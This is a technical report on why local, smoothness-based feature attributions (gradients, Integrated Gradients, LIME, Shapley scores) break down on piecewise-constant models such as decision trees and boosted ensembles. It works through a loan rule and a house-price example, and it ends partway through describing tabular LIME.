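# Why local, smoothness-based explanations break on discrete and discontinuous model behavior

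## What local explanations assume about a model

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output, such as a table row into a credit decision, a photograph into a label, or a stretch of text into probabilities for the next word. The parameters of a large model rarely show why an input led to an output, so researchers have built methods that probe a finished model from outside. A local explanation accounts for one output using the model's behavior around one input. It is usually a feature attribution, a list of numbers that give how much each input feature contributed to the output. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) list debugging, detecting discrimination and advising rejected applicants among the uses of such explanations in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They also point to the continuing debate over a right to explanation under European data-protection and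 AI law.

Most of these methods measure how a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. This explains the model only if small changes are informative, and in some very ordinary models they are not. Suppose a bank approves a loan application if yearly income is at least 40 (in thousands) and the debt ratio, the share of income that goes to repaying debt, is below 0.3. Let the model f return 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. This rule is a fair test because anyone can read it, and a good method applied to f should recover at least part of it.

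### Gradients, perturbations and surrogates

Gradient methods use calculus. The gradient of f at an input x is the list of its partial derivatives, and the attribution of feature i is the i-th of them:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by a step h gives a first-order estimate of the change in output: $f(x+h) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot h$. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Another variant, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input, where the baseline is the reference input against which an attribution measures change.

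Perturbation methods skip the derivative and run the model on altered inputs. The plainest of them, occlusion, swaps one feature for a reference value $x'_i$ and records the drop:

$$\phi_i(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x'_i \text{ in place of } x_i)$$

Shapley scores refine the idea by averaging such differences over all combinations of the other features, present or absent.

Surrogate methods fit a simple model g, usually linear, to imitate the complex one around x. LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, chooses the g that minimizes

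$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here each z is a random alteration of x, the weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls with distance from x, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complicated surrogates. The coefficients of the chosen g are the attribution.

The three families look different but mostly perform the same operation. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LIME, each pick the linear function that best matches the model over a set of altered inputs. The methods differ only in how they alter the inputs and how they measure mismatch. The plain gradient method adds random noise to x, in the limit where the noise's width shrinks to zero, and matches the linear function's slope to the model's. Occlusion and LIME switch features on and off and match outputs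 by squared error.

Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. An explanation that fits well over one cloud will, over some other cloud, err by at least the model's distance from the nearest linear function, measured at the point where the two differ most. For a linear model that distance is zero. Under the loan rule, two nearly identical applicants can have outputs 0 and 1, so the linear function with the smallest worst-case error is the constant one half, which has zero slope in both inputs.

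### Four separate assumptions

*Why Should I Trust You?* presents LIME's sampling as a way to proceed "without making any assumptions about f". The sampling needs none, but reading the coefficients as an explanation does require assumptions, and these are easier to judge one at a time.

Only gradient methods need the derivative to exist, and this is the mildest of the requirements. Many neural networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. These units create kinks where the network has no derivative, but an input almost never lands exactly on one. Even where the derivative exists, it can be useless. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) works through a one-unit network, $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, at the input (0, 0). The output and both derivatives are 0 there, yet moving to (1.5, 1.5) raises the output to 1. This function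 is continuous and depends on both features, so a zero gradient is poor evidence that a function is discontinuous or that a feature does not matter.

That example concerns the next requirement, that the derivative predict changes of the size someone cares about. A derivative describes the limit of ever smaller steps, while a patient wants to know the effect of losing ten kilograms. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) argue for replacing derivatives entirely with forward differences, $f(x+h) - f(x)$, where h is a meaningful step. This clearly helps with models built from decision trees, since a large enough step crosses the jump that the derivative misses. But a single difference hides the shape of the function between its two ends, and a reader may assume the slope is steady. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a measure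 of non-linearity, implemented in the package *fmeffects* (2023), which compares the model along the step with the straight line joining the endpoints. A value of 1 means that the line fits perfectly, and a negative value means that it fits worse than a constant equal to the model's average prediction over the step.

The case for gradients is strong when the classifier is differentiable and the data are continuous. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) prove in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that, in this setting, only the gradient gives scores whose error in predicting the effect of a small change in the input shrinks faster than the change itself. They also tested explanation methods on three datasets with logistic regression, where the true order of the feature weights is known. Gradient scores ranked the features perfectly, which is guaranteed because the derivatives of a logistic regression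 are proportional to its weights. LIME came close, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 1.00. Shapley scores did badly, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.27, partly because they measure departure from a typical input rather than slope.

The theorem leaves open how small a step must be. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a detector of unusual values whose score is $\sigma(x^2)$, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At x = −0.5 the score is about 0.56 and the derivative is negative. Moving right to 0 lowers the score to 0.5, as the derivative predicts, but moving on to 1 raises it to 0.73. The closer the input is to zero, the smaller the region in which even the derivative's sign is reliable.

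Perturbation and surrogate methods depend more heavily on a third condition, that the altered inputs are meaningful. A model's response to an input that is out of distribution, unlike anything in its training data, may have little to do with its normal use. In the loan example, an analyst who raises income and holds the debt ratio fixed also raises the applicant's debt payments. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the extreme case of two features that are always equal. Any method that changes one and keeps the other then evaluates the model only at points that never occur. Scholbeck and colleagues concede that forward differences are more prone to this problem than derivatives, because the longer step moves further from the data.

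Last, one score per feature suits a model whose features have roughly additive effects. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), an example from the same survey. Setting either feature to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, and the scores sum to 2 even though the output is 1. Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature a score of one half. These scores sum to the output, but neither is the effect of changing one feature alone. The loan rule has the same structure because it joins its two conditions with "and".

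### Smoothness as a premise

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives the second of these conditions a mathematical form. The paper starts from three properties that researchers often want of an attribution. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Sensitivity, as the paper defines it, requires an attribution of zero for any feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires the attribution for a sum of two models to equal the sum of their attributions.

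Suppose that f has continuous second derivatives, and expand it around a point $x_0$ into a constant, a linear part and a remainder R that contains the curvature. By linearity, one can attribute each piece separately. The constant gets zero, because no feature affects it. Each linear term depends on a single feature, so sensitivity gives nothing to the others, and completeness gives that feature its slope times its distance from the baseline $x'$. The result is

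$$\phi(x,f) = \nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-x') + \phi(x,R)$$

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. With $x_0 = x$ and a baseline of zero, the first term is exactly gradient times input. Any method with the three properties, however elaborate its own derivation, equals that cheap formula plus whatever it assigns to the remainder.

To control the remainder, Taimeskhanov and Garreau add a fourth property, Lipschitz continuity in the model: if two models differ by at most ε everywhere, their attributions at x differ by at most Lε for some constant L. (This concerns small changes to the model, and promises nothing about small changes to the input.) With all d features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they obtain

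$$\|\phi(x,R)\| \le \frac{L\,d}{2}\,M$$

where M is the greatest curvature of f anywhere in that range, measured as the norm of its matrix of second derivatives.

The result therefore explicitly assumes smoothness, and M measures how smooth the model is. When M is near zero, the choice among such methods hardly matters, because they all return nearly gradient times input. As M grows, the guarantee weakens until it rules nothing out, and at a jump M does not exist. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to ReLU networks by rounding off the kinks and letting the rounding shrink. This fails for a step because any continuous function differs from a step of height 1 by at least one half somewhere near the jump, so the two models never get as close as the Lipschitz property requires.

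They conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive and propose building attributions from indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. The loan rule is such a function. In two dimensions, the first feature's attribution is the average output over all values of the second feature. This attribution no longer uses a derivative and is no longer local in the second feature.

Differentiability alone does not satisfy the premise. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on a random finite sample of other inputs, beyond what the prediction alone settles. Which behaviors are possible depends on what the user already knows about the model. For a user who knows only that the model is differentiable, they prove that a gradient is completely uninformative. Their proof takes any differentiable function with the right prediction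 at x and bends it inside a tiny neighborhood of x until it has the reported gradient, which leaves its values on the sample unchanged. A limit on how fast the gradient can change, which is again a limit on curvature, does help, but a limit on the gradient's size does not. Their theorems cover tabular data, and they leave text and language models to later work.

### Four situations that look alike

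People describe several different things as discontinuous behavior, and the remedies differ.

In the simplest case, the function jumps. Consider an applicant to the bank with an income of 39 and a debt ratio of 0.2. The bank refuses, and would still refuse if the income were 38 or 39.5, or if the ratio were slightly different, so both partial derivatives are zero. They are also zero for a refused applicant with an income of 12 and a ratio of 0.6, and for an approved applicant with an income of 90 and a ratio of 0.1. The gradient is zero everywhere except on the border of the approval region, where income is exactly 40 or the ratio is exactly 0.3, and the gradient is undefined. This border has no area, so an applicant drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of falling on it. Real incomes cluster at round numbers, so a few applicants would have an income of exactly 40, but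 an undefined gradient is no more useful to them than a zero gradient.

Every decision tree behaves this way because trees are piecewise constant, with outputs that stay flat within each region and jump at the borders. Günther and colleagues use trees of depth three as an example. A zero gradient at x rules out only the trees with a cut passing exactly through x, so we learn effectively nothing about predictions on any finite sample.

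A smooth function can be so steep that it resembles a jump. Take a logistic curve with slope factor 50 and threshold 0.5,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50(x-0.5)}}$$

at x = 0.7. The output is 0.99995 and the gradient about 0.0023. By the first-order estimate, a move to 0.3 should lower the output by about 0.0009. The real change is about 0.9999, more than a thousand times as large. The derivative is correct as a derivative. For a step of 0.001 the estimate falls short by under 3 percent, but for a step of 0.01 it is already 23 percent too small, and almost all of the change happens between 0.41 and 0.59, well out of its reach. At the threshold itself the error reverses. The gradient there is 12.5, and the same step of 0.4 would have to change the output by 5, when the output can only range from 0 to 1.

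The largest second derivative of this curve is about 241. With one feature and a baseline of 0.3, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.9999. Gradient times distance accounts for 0.0009 of that, and the remainder for 0.999. The curvature bound allows a remainder as large as 241, so it holds but is too loose to be useful.

The steep curve has a usable slope everywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so adding up gradients over small enough steps recovers the full change. The loan rule has no slope to add up between a refused and an approved applicant, so this repair doesn't work on it.

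Language models are a third case, in which the function is smooth but its inputs are discrete. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by a vector, its token embedding. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a transformer, the standard architecture for such models, is a real-analytic function of these embeddings if its activation functions are analytic, as the common GELU is. Being real-analytic is a stronger property than having derivatives of every order. But prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary. The function has values and gradients at the points between two token embeddings, but those points correspond to no text, and the model was not trained on them.

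Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, under standard initialization and training, two different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token, even if the prompts differ by only one token. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. The smoothness theorem does not guarantee that a gradient predicts the size of the change from swapping a token, because an analytic function can be as steep as the logistic curve above. Potyka and colleagues blame the poor reputation of gradients on this mismatch between gradients and discrete changes, citing word occurrences and whole-number pixel values. Their explanation is plausible for text but incomplete, because gradients also fail on the steep curve, where the inputs are continuous.

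Finally, a discrete output can be computed from a smooth score. Suppose the earlier detector, with score $\sigma(x^2)$, raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.7. At x = 0.9 the score is 0.692, so there is no alarm. The gradient of the score is 0.38, which predicts a score of 0.711 at x = 0.95, and the true value is 0.711. The alarm switches on between the two points, at about x = 0.92, but its gradient is zero at both. Here a local explanation works well if it explains the score rather than the alarm.

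This is why Sarpong and Commey begin their checklist for attribution studies by asking authors to state which scalar output they explain, such as a probability, a raw score before its conversion into a probability, or a loss. The choice can determine whether a local estimate is accurate. For the steep logistic curve, the raw score is $50(x - 0.5)$, a straight line. Its gradient is 50, so the first-order estimate for the step from 0.7 to 0.3 is −20, which is exact. The loan rule has no smooth underlying score, so it can't be explained this way.

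### Choices that an attribution hides

A printed list of attributions does not show which scalar output was chosen for explanation. Sarpong and Commey organize their survey around five more such choices, and the loan rule illustrates most of them.

| Choice | What it settles | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the absence of a feature means | Missing income replaced by that of any applicant, or only of applicants with the same debt ratio |
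| Reference | The point of comparison (the baseline) | An applicant with no income, or an average one |
| Path | The route from baseline to input | Income and debt ratio changing together, or one after the other |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as local | Incomes within 1 of the applicant's, or within 20 |
| Conservation rule | How a quantity passes backward through a network's layers with its total preserved | No counterpart, since the rule has no layers |

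No single method involves all five. Integrated Gradients requires a reference and a path, LIME requires a perturbation distribution, and Shapley scores require a value function. Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation use conservation rules as they divide the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn.

The product $x_1 x_2$ shows how the choice of baseline can change an explanation. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients divides the output at (1, 1) equally between the two features. With the baseline (1, 0), it attributes the whole output to the second feature, because only that feature changes between the baseline and the input. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and both attributions are correct for their own baselines. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement among methods to such differences in settings. They cite a study by Krishna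 and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods share their settings.

The argument is convincing for disagreements, but careful reporting has a limit because all five are choices the analyst makes, while curvature and jumps are properties of the model. When a gradient vanishes, the survey recommends choosing a path and integrating the gradient along it. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at x = 1, the slope is a misleading 0.034, while integrating from the baseline 0 gives the correct difference of 0.993. This method requires a function that is differentiable along the path. An analyst who fully documents a path through the loan rule can still find only zero gradients.

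## Integrated Gradients on a boosted-tree model of house prices

The loan rule is tiny, but many working models consist of the same kind of step. A boosted ensemble, a standard choice for predicting prices or credit risk from a table, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees:

$$F(x) = \sum_m T_m(x)$$

Training builds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. In a model of house prices, one tree might add 0.20 to the predicted logarithm of the price when the living area is at least 1,500 square feet, and another might add 0.15 when the build quality is at least 7 out of 10. Each tree is piecewise constant, so their sum is too. The gradient of the sum is zero inside every constant region and undefined on the borders, even if hundreds of small steps make its graph look smooth.

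Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced for neural networks in 2017, follows the straight line $x(t) = x' + t\,(x - x')$ from the baseline $x'$ at t = 0 to the input x at t = 1. The attribution of feature j is

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(t))}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

People trust the method largely because of its axioms. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, list six that attributions of this kind aim to satisfy. Completeness and linearity have the meanings given earlier. Sensitivity requires that a feature get some credit if changing it alone changes the output. The dummy axiom, which this report earlier called sensitivity, requires that a feature get no credit if it never affects the output. Invariance requires the same attributions for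 any two models that give the same output on every input, however they are implemented. Symmetry requires that the order in which a model takes its features make no difference.

For a smooth function, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the slope along a path gives the total change. If we apply the formula with ordinary derivatives to a boosted ensemble, every attribution is zero. Completeness then fails for any house whose predicted price differs from the baseline's.

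### Missed and inflated jumps

Software usually approximates the integral by averaging gradients at M evenly spaced points on the path. In *TreeIG*, Hentschel (2026) gives the usual range of M as 20 to 1,000. Since a tree has no useful derivative, a numerical version has to estimate one by changing each feature slightly and dividing the change in output by the change in the feature.

Suppose M is 20 and each nudge covers a hundredth of the path. The 20 windows then cover a fifth of the path, so a jump of size 1 has a four in five chance of falling between them, in which case its estimated contribution is 0. If the jump falls inside a window, the estimated slope there is 1/0.01 = 100, and averaging over all 20 slopes gives an estimated contribution of 5. The estimates average to the correct value of 1 over all possible positions of the jump, but each one is either 0 or 5.

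Hentschel shows both errors on a single tree with one feature. The path crosses five splits, and the prediction changes by 1 in total. With 5 points, every window misses every split and the estimate is 0. With either 20 or 100 points, the estimate is 1.155. With about 1,000 points, it is 1.008, an error below one percent that an analyst could accept for one tree.

The larger experiment uses the Ames housing data, a standard set of 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa. Each house has 80 features. One-hot encoding expands these to 292 by replacing each categorical feature, such as the neighborhood, with a separate 0-or-1 column for each possible value. Hentschel trained a boosted ensemble with default settings to predict the logarithm of the sale price, and used the average of all inputs as the baseline. The completeness error is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the true change in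 prediction, and the table gives it as a multiple of that change.

| Method | Path points | Median error | 95th percentile | Largest error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 20 | 1.00 | 8.46 | 45.09 | 54 |
| Numerical | 200 | 4.45 | 22.66 | 73.34 | 549 |
| Numerical | 1,000 | 0.86 | 6.34 | 12.43 | 2,764 |
| TreeIG (exact) | none needed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0082 |

All-zero attributions would give an error of 1.00, so at 20 points the method probably returned all zeros for many houses. The typical error was more than four times as large at 200 points, presumably because more windows contained a step and overstated its effect. Even at 1,000 points, the attributions for a typical house missed the total by 86 percent of its size. A user who ran only the 20-point and 200-point versions would reasonably conclude that more computation made the attributions worse.

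The numerical runs covered only 100 houses because they were so slow, while the exact method covered all 2,930. Hentschel says the numerical method took roughly 2,700 times as long at 1,000 points, but the printed times give a ratio of about 337,000, so one of these figures must be wrong. The exact method is far faster either way. The comparison is a little artificial, though, because according to Hentschel no mainstream software offers numerical Integrated Gradients for trees. The experiment shows why the obvious approach fails, but it doesn't show that the exact method improves on one people use.

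### From an integral to a sum of jumps

The repair starts by replacing a jump with a ramp. Let a function step from a to b at the threshold c, and smooth the step into a ramp of width ε. The slope on the ramp is (b − a)/ε, over a distance of ε, so its integral is b − a however narrow the ramp becomes. In the limit the slope turns into an impulse, written with the Dirac delta δ, which is zero everywhere except at one point and has a total area of 1:

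$$f'(x) = (b-a)\,\delta(x-c)$$

The ordinary derivative does not capture this impulse because it is computed at one point at a time. The integral depends only on the impulse's area, which is the size of the jump. In this sense, a step is the limit of the logistic curve as the curve gets steeper.

Now let the path from $x'$ to x cross a split that compares feature j with the threshold c. The crossing happens at

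$$t = \frac{c - x'_j}{x_j - x'_j}$$

If the prediction jumps by Δ there, the impulse in the partial derivative contributes $\Delta/(x_j - x'_j)$ to the integral, because feature j moves along the path at speed $x_j - x'_j$. The factor in front of the integral cancels the denominator and leaves Δ. The attribution is therefore a plain sum over the crossings q that involve feature j:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{q\,:\,j_q = j} \Delta_q$$

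Completeness holds because the jumps along the path add up to the difference between the model's predictions at its two ends. Hentschel calls the computation TreeIG.

1. For each split in a tree, skip it if its feature has the same value in the baseline and the input. Otherwise compute the crossing time t, and skip the split if t lies outside the range from 0 to 1.
2. Send a point from just before the crossing down the tree. If it doesn't reach this split, the split lies in a branch that the path is not visiting at that moment, so discard it.
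3. Subtract the prediction just before the crossing from the prediction just after it, and add the difference to the score of the split's feature.
4. Repeat for every tree and add the scores, which linearity permits.

A small invented ensemble illustrates the calculation. It contains the two trees described at the start of this section and a third that splits on quality first. The third tree assigns a house with quality of at least 5 a value of 0.10 if its area is at least 1,800 square feet and 0.04 otherwise. It assigns a house of lower quality 0.01 if its area is at least 1,600 square feet and 0 otherwise. The baseline house has 1,000 square feet and quality 4, and the house to explain has 2,000 square feet and quality 8.

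| t | Split | Jump | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Quality 5, third tree | +0.04 | Quality |
| 0.50 | Area 1,500, first tree | +0.20 | Area |
| 0.60 | Area 1,600, third tree | none | Discarded: by now quality is above 5 |
| 0.75 | Quality 7, second tree | +0.15 | Quality |
| 0.80 | Area 1,800, third tree | +0.06 | Area |

Area receives 0.26 and quality 0.19. These sum to 0.45, which is exactly the difference in predicted log price and corresponds to a price about 57 percent higher.

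TreeIG's zero errors in the Ames table follow from this construction, so they aren't evidence that the credit went to the right features. Hentschel tests this more directly in a simulation in the same paper, fitting boosted trees of growing size to the smooth function $\sin x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2^2 + \tfrac34 x_1x_2$, whose Integrated Gradients can be worked out by hand. With five one-split trees, the TreeIG attributions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 for $x_1$ and 0.70 for $x_2$. With 200 trees of depth four, both correlations were 0.99, and the average path crossed 140 splits. So the sum of jumps approaches ordinary Integrated Gradients as the trees approach a smooth function. The simulation uses Integrated Gradients as the correct answer, so it doesn't test whether Integrated Gradients is itself a good account of a prediction.

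ReLU networks allow a similar exact calculation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an algorithm that cuts the path wherever a unit switches on or off. The gradient is constant within each piece, so the integral is a finite sum of each piece's slope times its length. Because the network's output is continuous, this sum has none of the jumps that make up the entire calculation for a tree.

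### Models that mix trees and networks

In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) extended the method to models that have both, seven years before TreeIG. They worked at ZestFinance, a company focused on loan underwriting, where a single score might combine a boosted ensemble with a neural network. A lender that wants to approve a fixed share of applicants may then convert the score into a rank, which further changes the function's shape. The rank decides the application, so the company needed to explain it.

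The method splits the function along the path into a continuous part and a piecewise constant part. For each feature, it integrates the gradient of the continuous part and adds the jumps of the piecewise constant part. It requires every discontinuity to be perpendicular to a feature's axis, as the splits in ordinary decision trees are.

Merrill and colleagues also saw a gap in the ramp argument. With several features, one can smooth the same step in many ways, and different smoothings lead to different credit in the limit. They use ramps that are constant in every direction parallel to the border, so that all the credit goes to the feature that crosses it, and they justify this choice with additional axioms. These include that the credit may depend only on the model's behavior near the path, that a feature that doesn't change gets no credit, and that reversing the path reverses the sign of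 every feature's credit. They prove that only one attribution satisfies all the axioms for a given model and pair of endpoints.

Ward and two colleagues, who had all worked on the 2019 paper, then published an algorithm for trees that uses the same crossing-time formula as TreeIG. It starts at the top of a tree with the whole path. At each split, if both ends of the current stretch fall on the same side, the algorithm follows that branch. Otherwise, it cuts the stretch at the crossing time and sends each piece down its own branch. Hentschel credits Merrill and colleagues with the treatment of an isolated jump. TreeIG's contribution is therefore mostly the derivation with impulses, the tests against numerical integration, and a maintained software package.

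The 2019 method also covers a case that the basic sum leaves open, in which the path crosses splits on two features at the same moment. Write $f_{+-}$ for the prediction at a point just beyond the border of feature 1 but not yet beyond that of feature 2, and so on for the other three corners. Feature 1 then receives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,(f_{+-}-f_{--}) + \tfrac12\,(f_{++}-f_{-+})$$

Each tied feature's credit is the average of the effect of crossing its border first and the effect of crossing it last. Shapley scores also average over orders, but here the averaging is done within a tiny box around the crossing point. For k features the box has $2^k$ corners, so the amount of computation grows quickly. Merrill and colleagues found at most a few ties in every thousand crossings in their studies, and Hentschel also calls them rare.

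With one-hot columns, whether several features cross their thresholds at the same point on the path may depend on the baseline. Some tree libraries, including scikit-learn, put a threshold midway between neighboring observed values, which is 0.5 for a 0-or-1 column. If the baseline is a real house in another neighborhood, every one-hot column that changes will cross its threshold at t = 0.5. The Ames test mostly avoids these ties because its baseline is an average, with values such as 0.1 instead of 0 or 1. Ward and colleagues see an advantage in the extreme case, where every feature is either present or absent. All the features that change then tie, and the 2019 method returns ordinary Shapley scores.

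### The loan rule from two baselines

The loan rule is itself a small decision tree, so the repaired method applies to it. Take an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 0.2, whom the bank approves, and compare this applicant with one whom it refuses, with an income of 20 and a ratio of 0.5. Income reaches its threshold of 40 at

$$t = \frac{40-20}{60-20} = 0.5$$

and the debt ratio reaches 0.3 at

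$$t = \frac{0.3-0.5}{0.2-0.5} \approx 0.67$$

When income crosses its threshold, the debt ratio is still too high and the output stays at 0. The output jumps to 1 when the debt ratio crosses its own threshold, so the debt ratio gets a score of 1 and income gets 0.

If the baseline's debt ratio is lowered to 0.35 and nothing else changes, the bank still refuses the baseline applicant. Income still crosses its threshold at 0.5 along the path, but the debt ratio now crosses at about 0.33. Income therefore gets all the credit, because when a rule joins its conditions with "and", only the last condition the path meets changes the decision. Both attributions are exact and complete, but each gives all the credit for the same approval to a different feature, and neither shows that the rule requires both conditions.

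The switch happens at a baseline ratio of 0.4, where the two crossings coincide and the formula for ties gives each feature half the credit. Moving the baseline ratio across that value, however slightly, flips the whole explanation. A small change in the applicant's own values can do the same. From the baseline (20, 0.4), the approval of an applicant with an income of 60 is attributed entirely to debt if their ratio is 0.21 and entirely to income if it is 0.19. The repaired attribution is therefore discontinuous, like the model. In a boosted ensemble the effect should usually be milder, since a change in the order of two crossings reassigns only the jumps of the trees in which those splits interact.

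The attribution also depends on the scale used to record a feature. On the path from (20, 0.45), the debt ratio crosses its threshold at t = 0.6, after income, and gets the credit. If the bank records the logarithm of income and adjusts its threshold to match, every decision stays the same, but income now crosses at about t = 0.63 and gets the credit instead. Ward and colleagues point out that this sensitivity to scale affects straight-line methods in general, but not Shapley scores for a fixed baseline.

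They explain the difference in terms of paths. These Shapley scores equal the average of the integrals along every path that changes one feature at a time from its baseline value to its final value. The loan rule has two such paths, and each gives the credit to the feature that changes last. Each feature therefore averages one half, from either of the baselines above.

The averaged routes aren't always better, because they can pass through combinations of values that are rare in the training data. Ward and colleagues trained a tree-based classifier on 600 points clustered along a diagonal, and the straight-line and Shapley attributions both gave the two features nearly equal credit. When they retrained it with up to 200 additional points scattered over the whole square, the straight-line attributions changed little, but the Shapley scores favored one feature by as much as six to one. They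 prefer the straight line when there is no other reason to choose a particular path, since it usually stays closer to the data. But the true class boundary in their simulation bends away from the diagonal, and the straight-line attributions were stable partly because their path missed that region. Ward and colleagues decline to call either method better, and ask readers to interpret each explanation in light of its path.

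Merrill and colleagues called their attributions "objective, not subjective" because the axioms leave no free choices. That is true once someone has fixed the model and the two endpoints. But for the loan rule, the choice of one endpoint determines the entire attribution, and exact arithmetic removes only the numerical error.

A better baseline can at least make it clearer what question the attributions answer. The average house in the Ames test lies partly in every neighborhood, so no such house exists. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, published seven weeks after the June experiment, also objects to average-input baselines because a nonlinear model's prediction for the average input generally differs from the average outcome, so the attributions add up to the wrong total. Hentschel proposes asking why a prediction differs from a neutral one, which for house prices is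 the average outcome, and averaging Integrated Gradients over real inputs whose predictions are close to that value. This should work well when many houses have near-average predictions. It works less well on the loan rule, which never returns an average value such as a 60 percent approval rate. One can still weight approved and refused applicants so that their outputs average 0.6, but no single applicant is neutral.

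### Forests, completeness checks and TreeSHAP

For boosted classifiers, TreeIG explains the raw score, a sum over trees that the model then converts into a probability. Hentschel leaves out classifiers that average class probabilities or votes, as many random forests do, because they have no such additive score. TreeIG also works on forests that predict a number, such as a price.

The exclusion comes from the choice of which output to explain, not from the mathematics, since an average of step functions is still a step function. The classifier in the experiment by Ward and colleagues was such an average. Log odds are the usual substitute for a raw score, but they become infinite when every tree gives a class zero probability. The TreeIG package therefore has a separate numerical fallback for these models, and the user must set a minimum probability in such cases. The exact version also doesn't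 support splits on unencoded categories or special routing for missing values, according to PyPI's *TreeIG*, the package's listing as of September 2026.

A numerical fallback like this again raises the question of how to check the results. Hentschel describes one that treats the model as a black box. It evaluates the model at points along the path, finds the intervals in which the output changes, and then moves one feature at a time across each such interval to see which feature causes the change. The total is exact for any spacing of points, because the changes always add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends, but the division among features can be wrong. If both of the loan rule's crossings fall inside one interval, moving either income or debt alone changes nothing, so the procedure has to divide the credit by convention, perhaps equally. From the baseline (20, 0.5),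 the exact answer gives all the credit to debt. The completeness error is zero for both the conventional split and the exact answer, and according to the package's listing, a small error of this kind doesn't establish accurate credit for individual features. Narrower intervals solve the problem here because the two crossings happen at different points on the path.

Hentschel also compared TreeIG with TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley scores for trees. Across the Ames data, the two methods rank the features almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in the text and 1.00 in the figure. Both rank overall quality, living area and year built as important. This agreement helps rule out gross programming errors, but it is weak evidence that the attributions are correct, because the comparison pools 2,930 houses and a few strong features would probably lead any sensible ranking. Pooling can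 also hide complete disagreement about individual cases. For example, suppose the approved loan applicant is explained from many baselines with an income of 20, half with debt ratios above 0.4 and half with ratios between 0.3 and 0.4. The average attribution is one half for each feature, exactly as with Shapley scores, even though each individual attribution gives one feature all the credit and the other none.

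Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two such methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right for the choice between the straight line and the averaged routes. But it doesn't apply to the numerical version in the Ames table, which failed to satisfy its own axioms.

### Estimating a gradient from the tree

Another repair keeps gradients and changes what they describe. Wycoff (2024), in *Regression Trees Know Calculus*, starts from the fact that a regression tree stores an average outcome at each node. Suppose that a node covers the values of a feature from l to u and splits them in the middle. If the data follow a straight line with slope a, the averages on the two sides differ by a times half the width. One can therefore estimate the slope as

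$$\hat a = \frac{2\,(v_{\text{right}} - v_{\text{left}})}{u - l}$$

where the two values v are the averages in the node's children. Wycoff proves that, for a function with continuous derivatives, these estimates converge to its gradient as the data and the depth of the tree grow without limit. Averaging them along a path then gives an estimate of Integrated Gradients. Wycoff tried this on random forests that tell apart handwritten digits, with 500 points per path. For a zero against an eight, the highlighted pixels lay at the crossing in the middle of the eight and on the left and right sides of the zero, which is where the two shapes differ.

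The estimate describes the smooth relationship that the tree approximates, while the tree's gradient remains zero. This suits an analyst who wants to know how house prices respond to living area and regards the steps as an artifact of the fit. Someone who has to explain why this model gave this price needs the jumps, because the model uses them to compute the price. The method also requires very deep trees when many features matter, since each feature needs its own splits before it has a slope. It also assumes that there is a smooth relationship to recover, and the loan rule has none. Wycoff leaves open whether the estimates converge to anything when the underlying function isn't differentiable.

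## LIME on a decision tree

LIME doesn't compute a derivative, so its linear surrogate can capture part of a jump that a gradient misses. How much it captures depends on how LIME samples and weights its altered inputs.

### The steps of tabular LIME

LIME's software for tabular data differs from the general formula given earlier, mainly because it describes each feature by a range of values. The version for text removes words and has no ranges. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes the default settings, under which the software explains an input x as follows.

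1. It cuts each feature at the quartiles of a training set, which gives four bins with a quarter of the data in each.
2. It creates 5,000 new inputs. For each feature of a new input, it picks one of the four bins at random and then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. It treats the features separately, so any correlation between them disappears.
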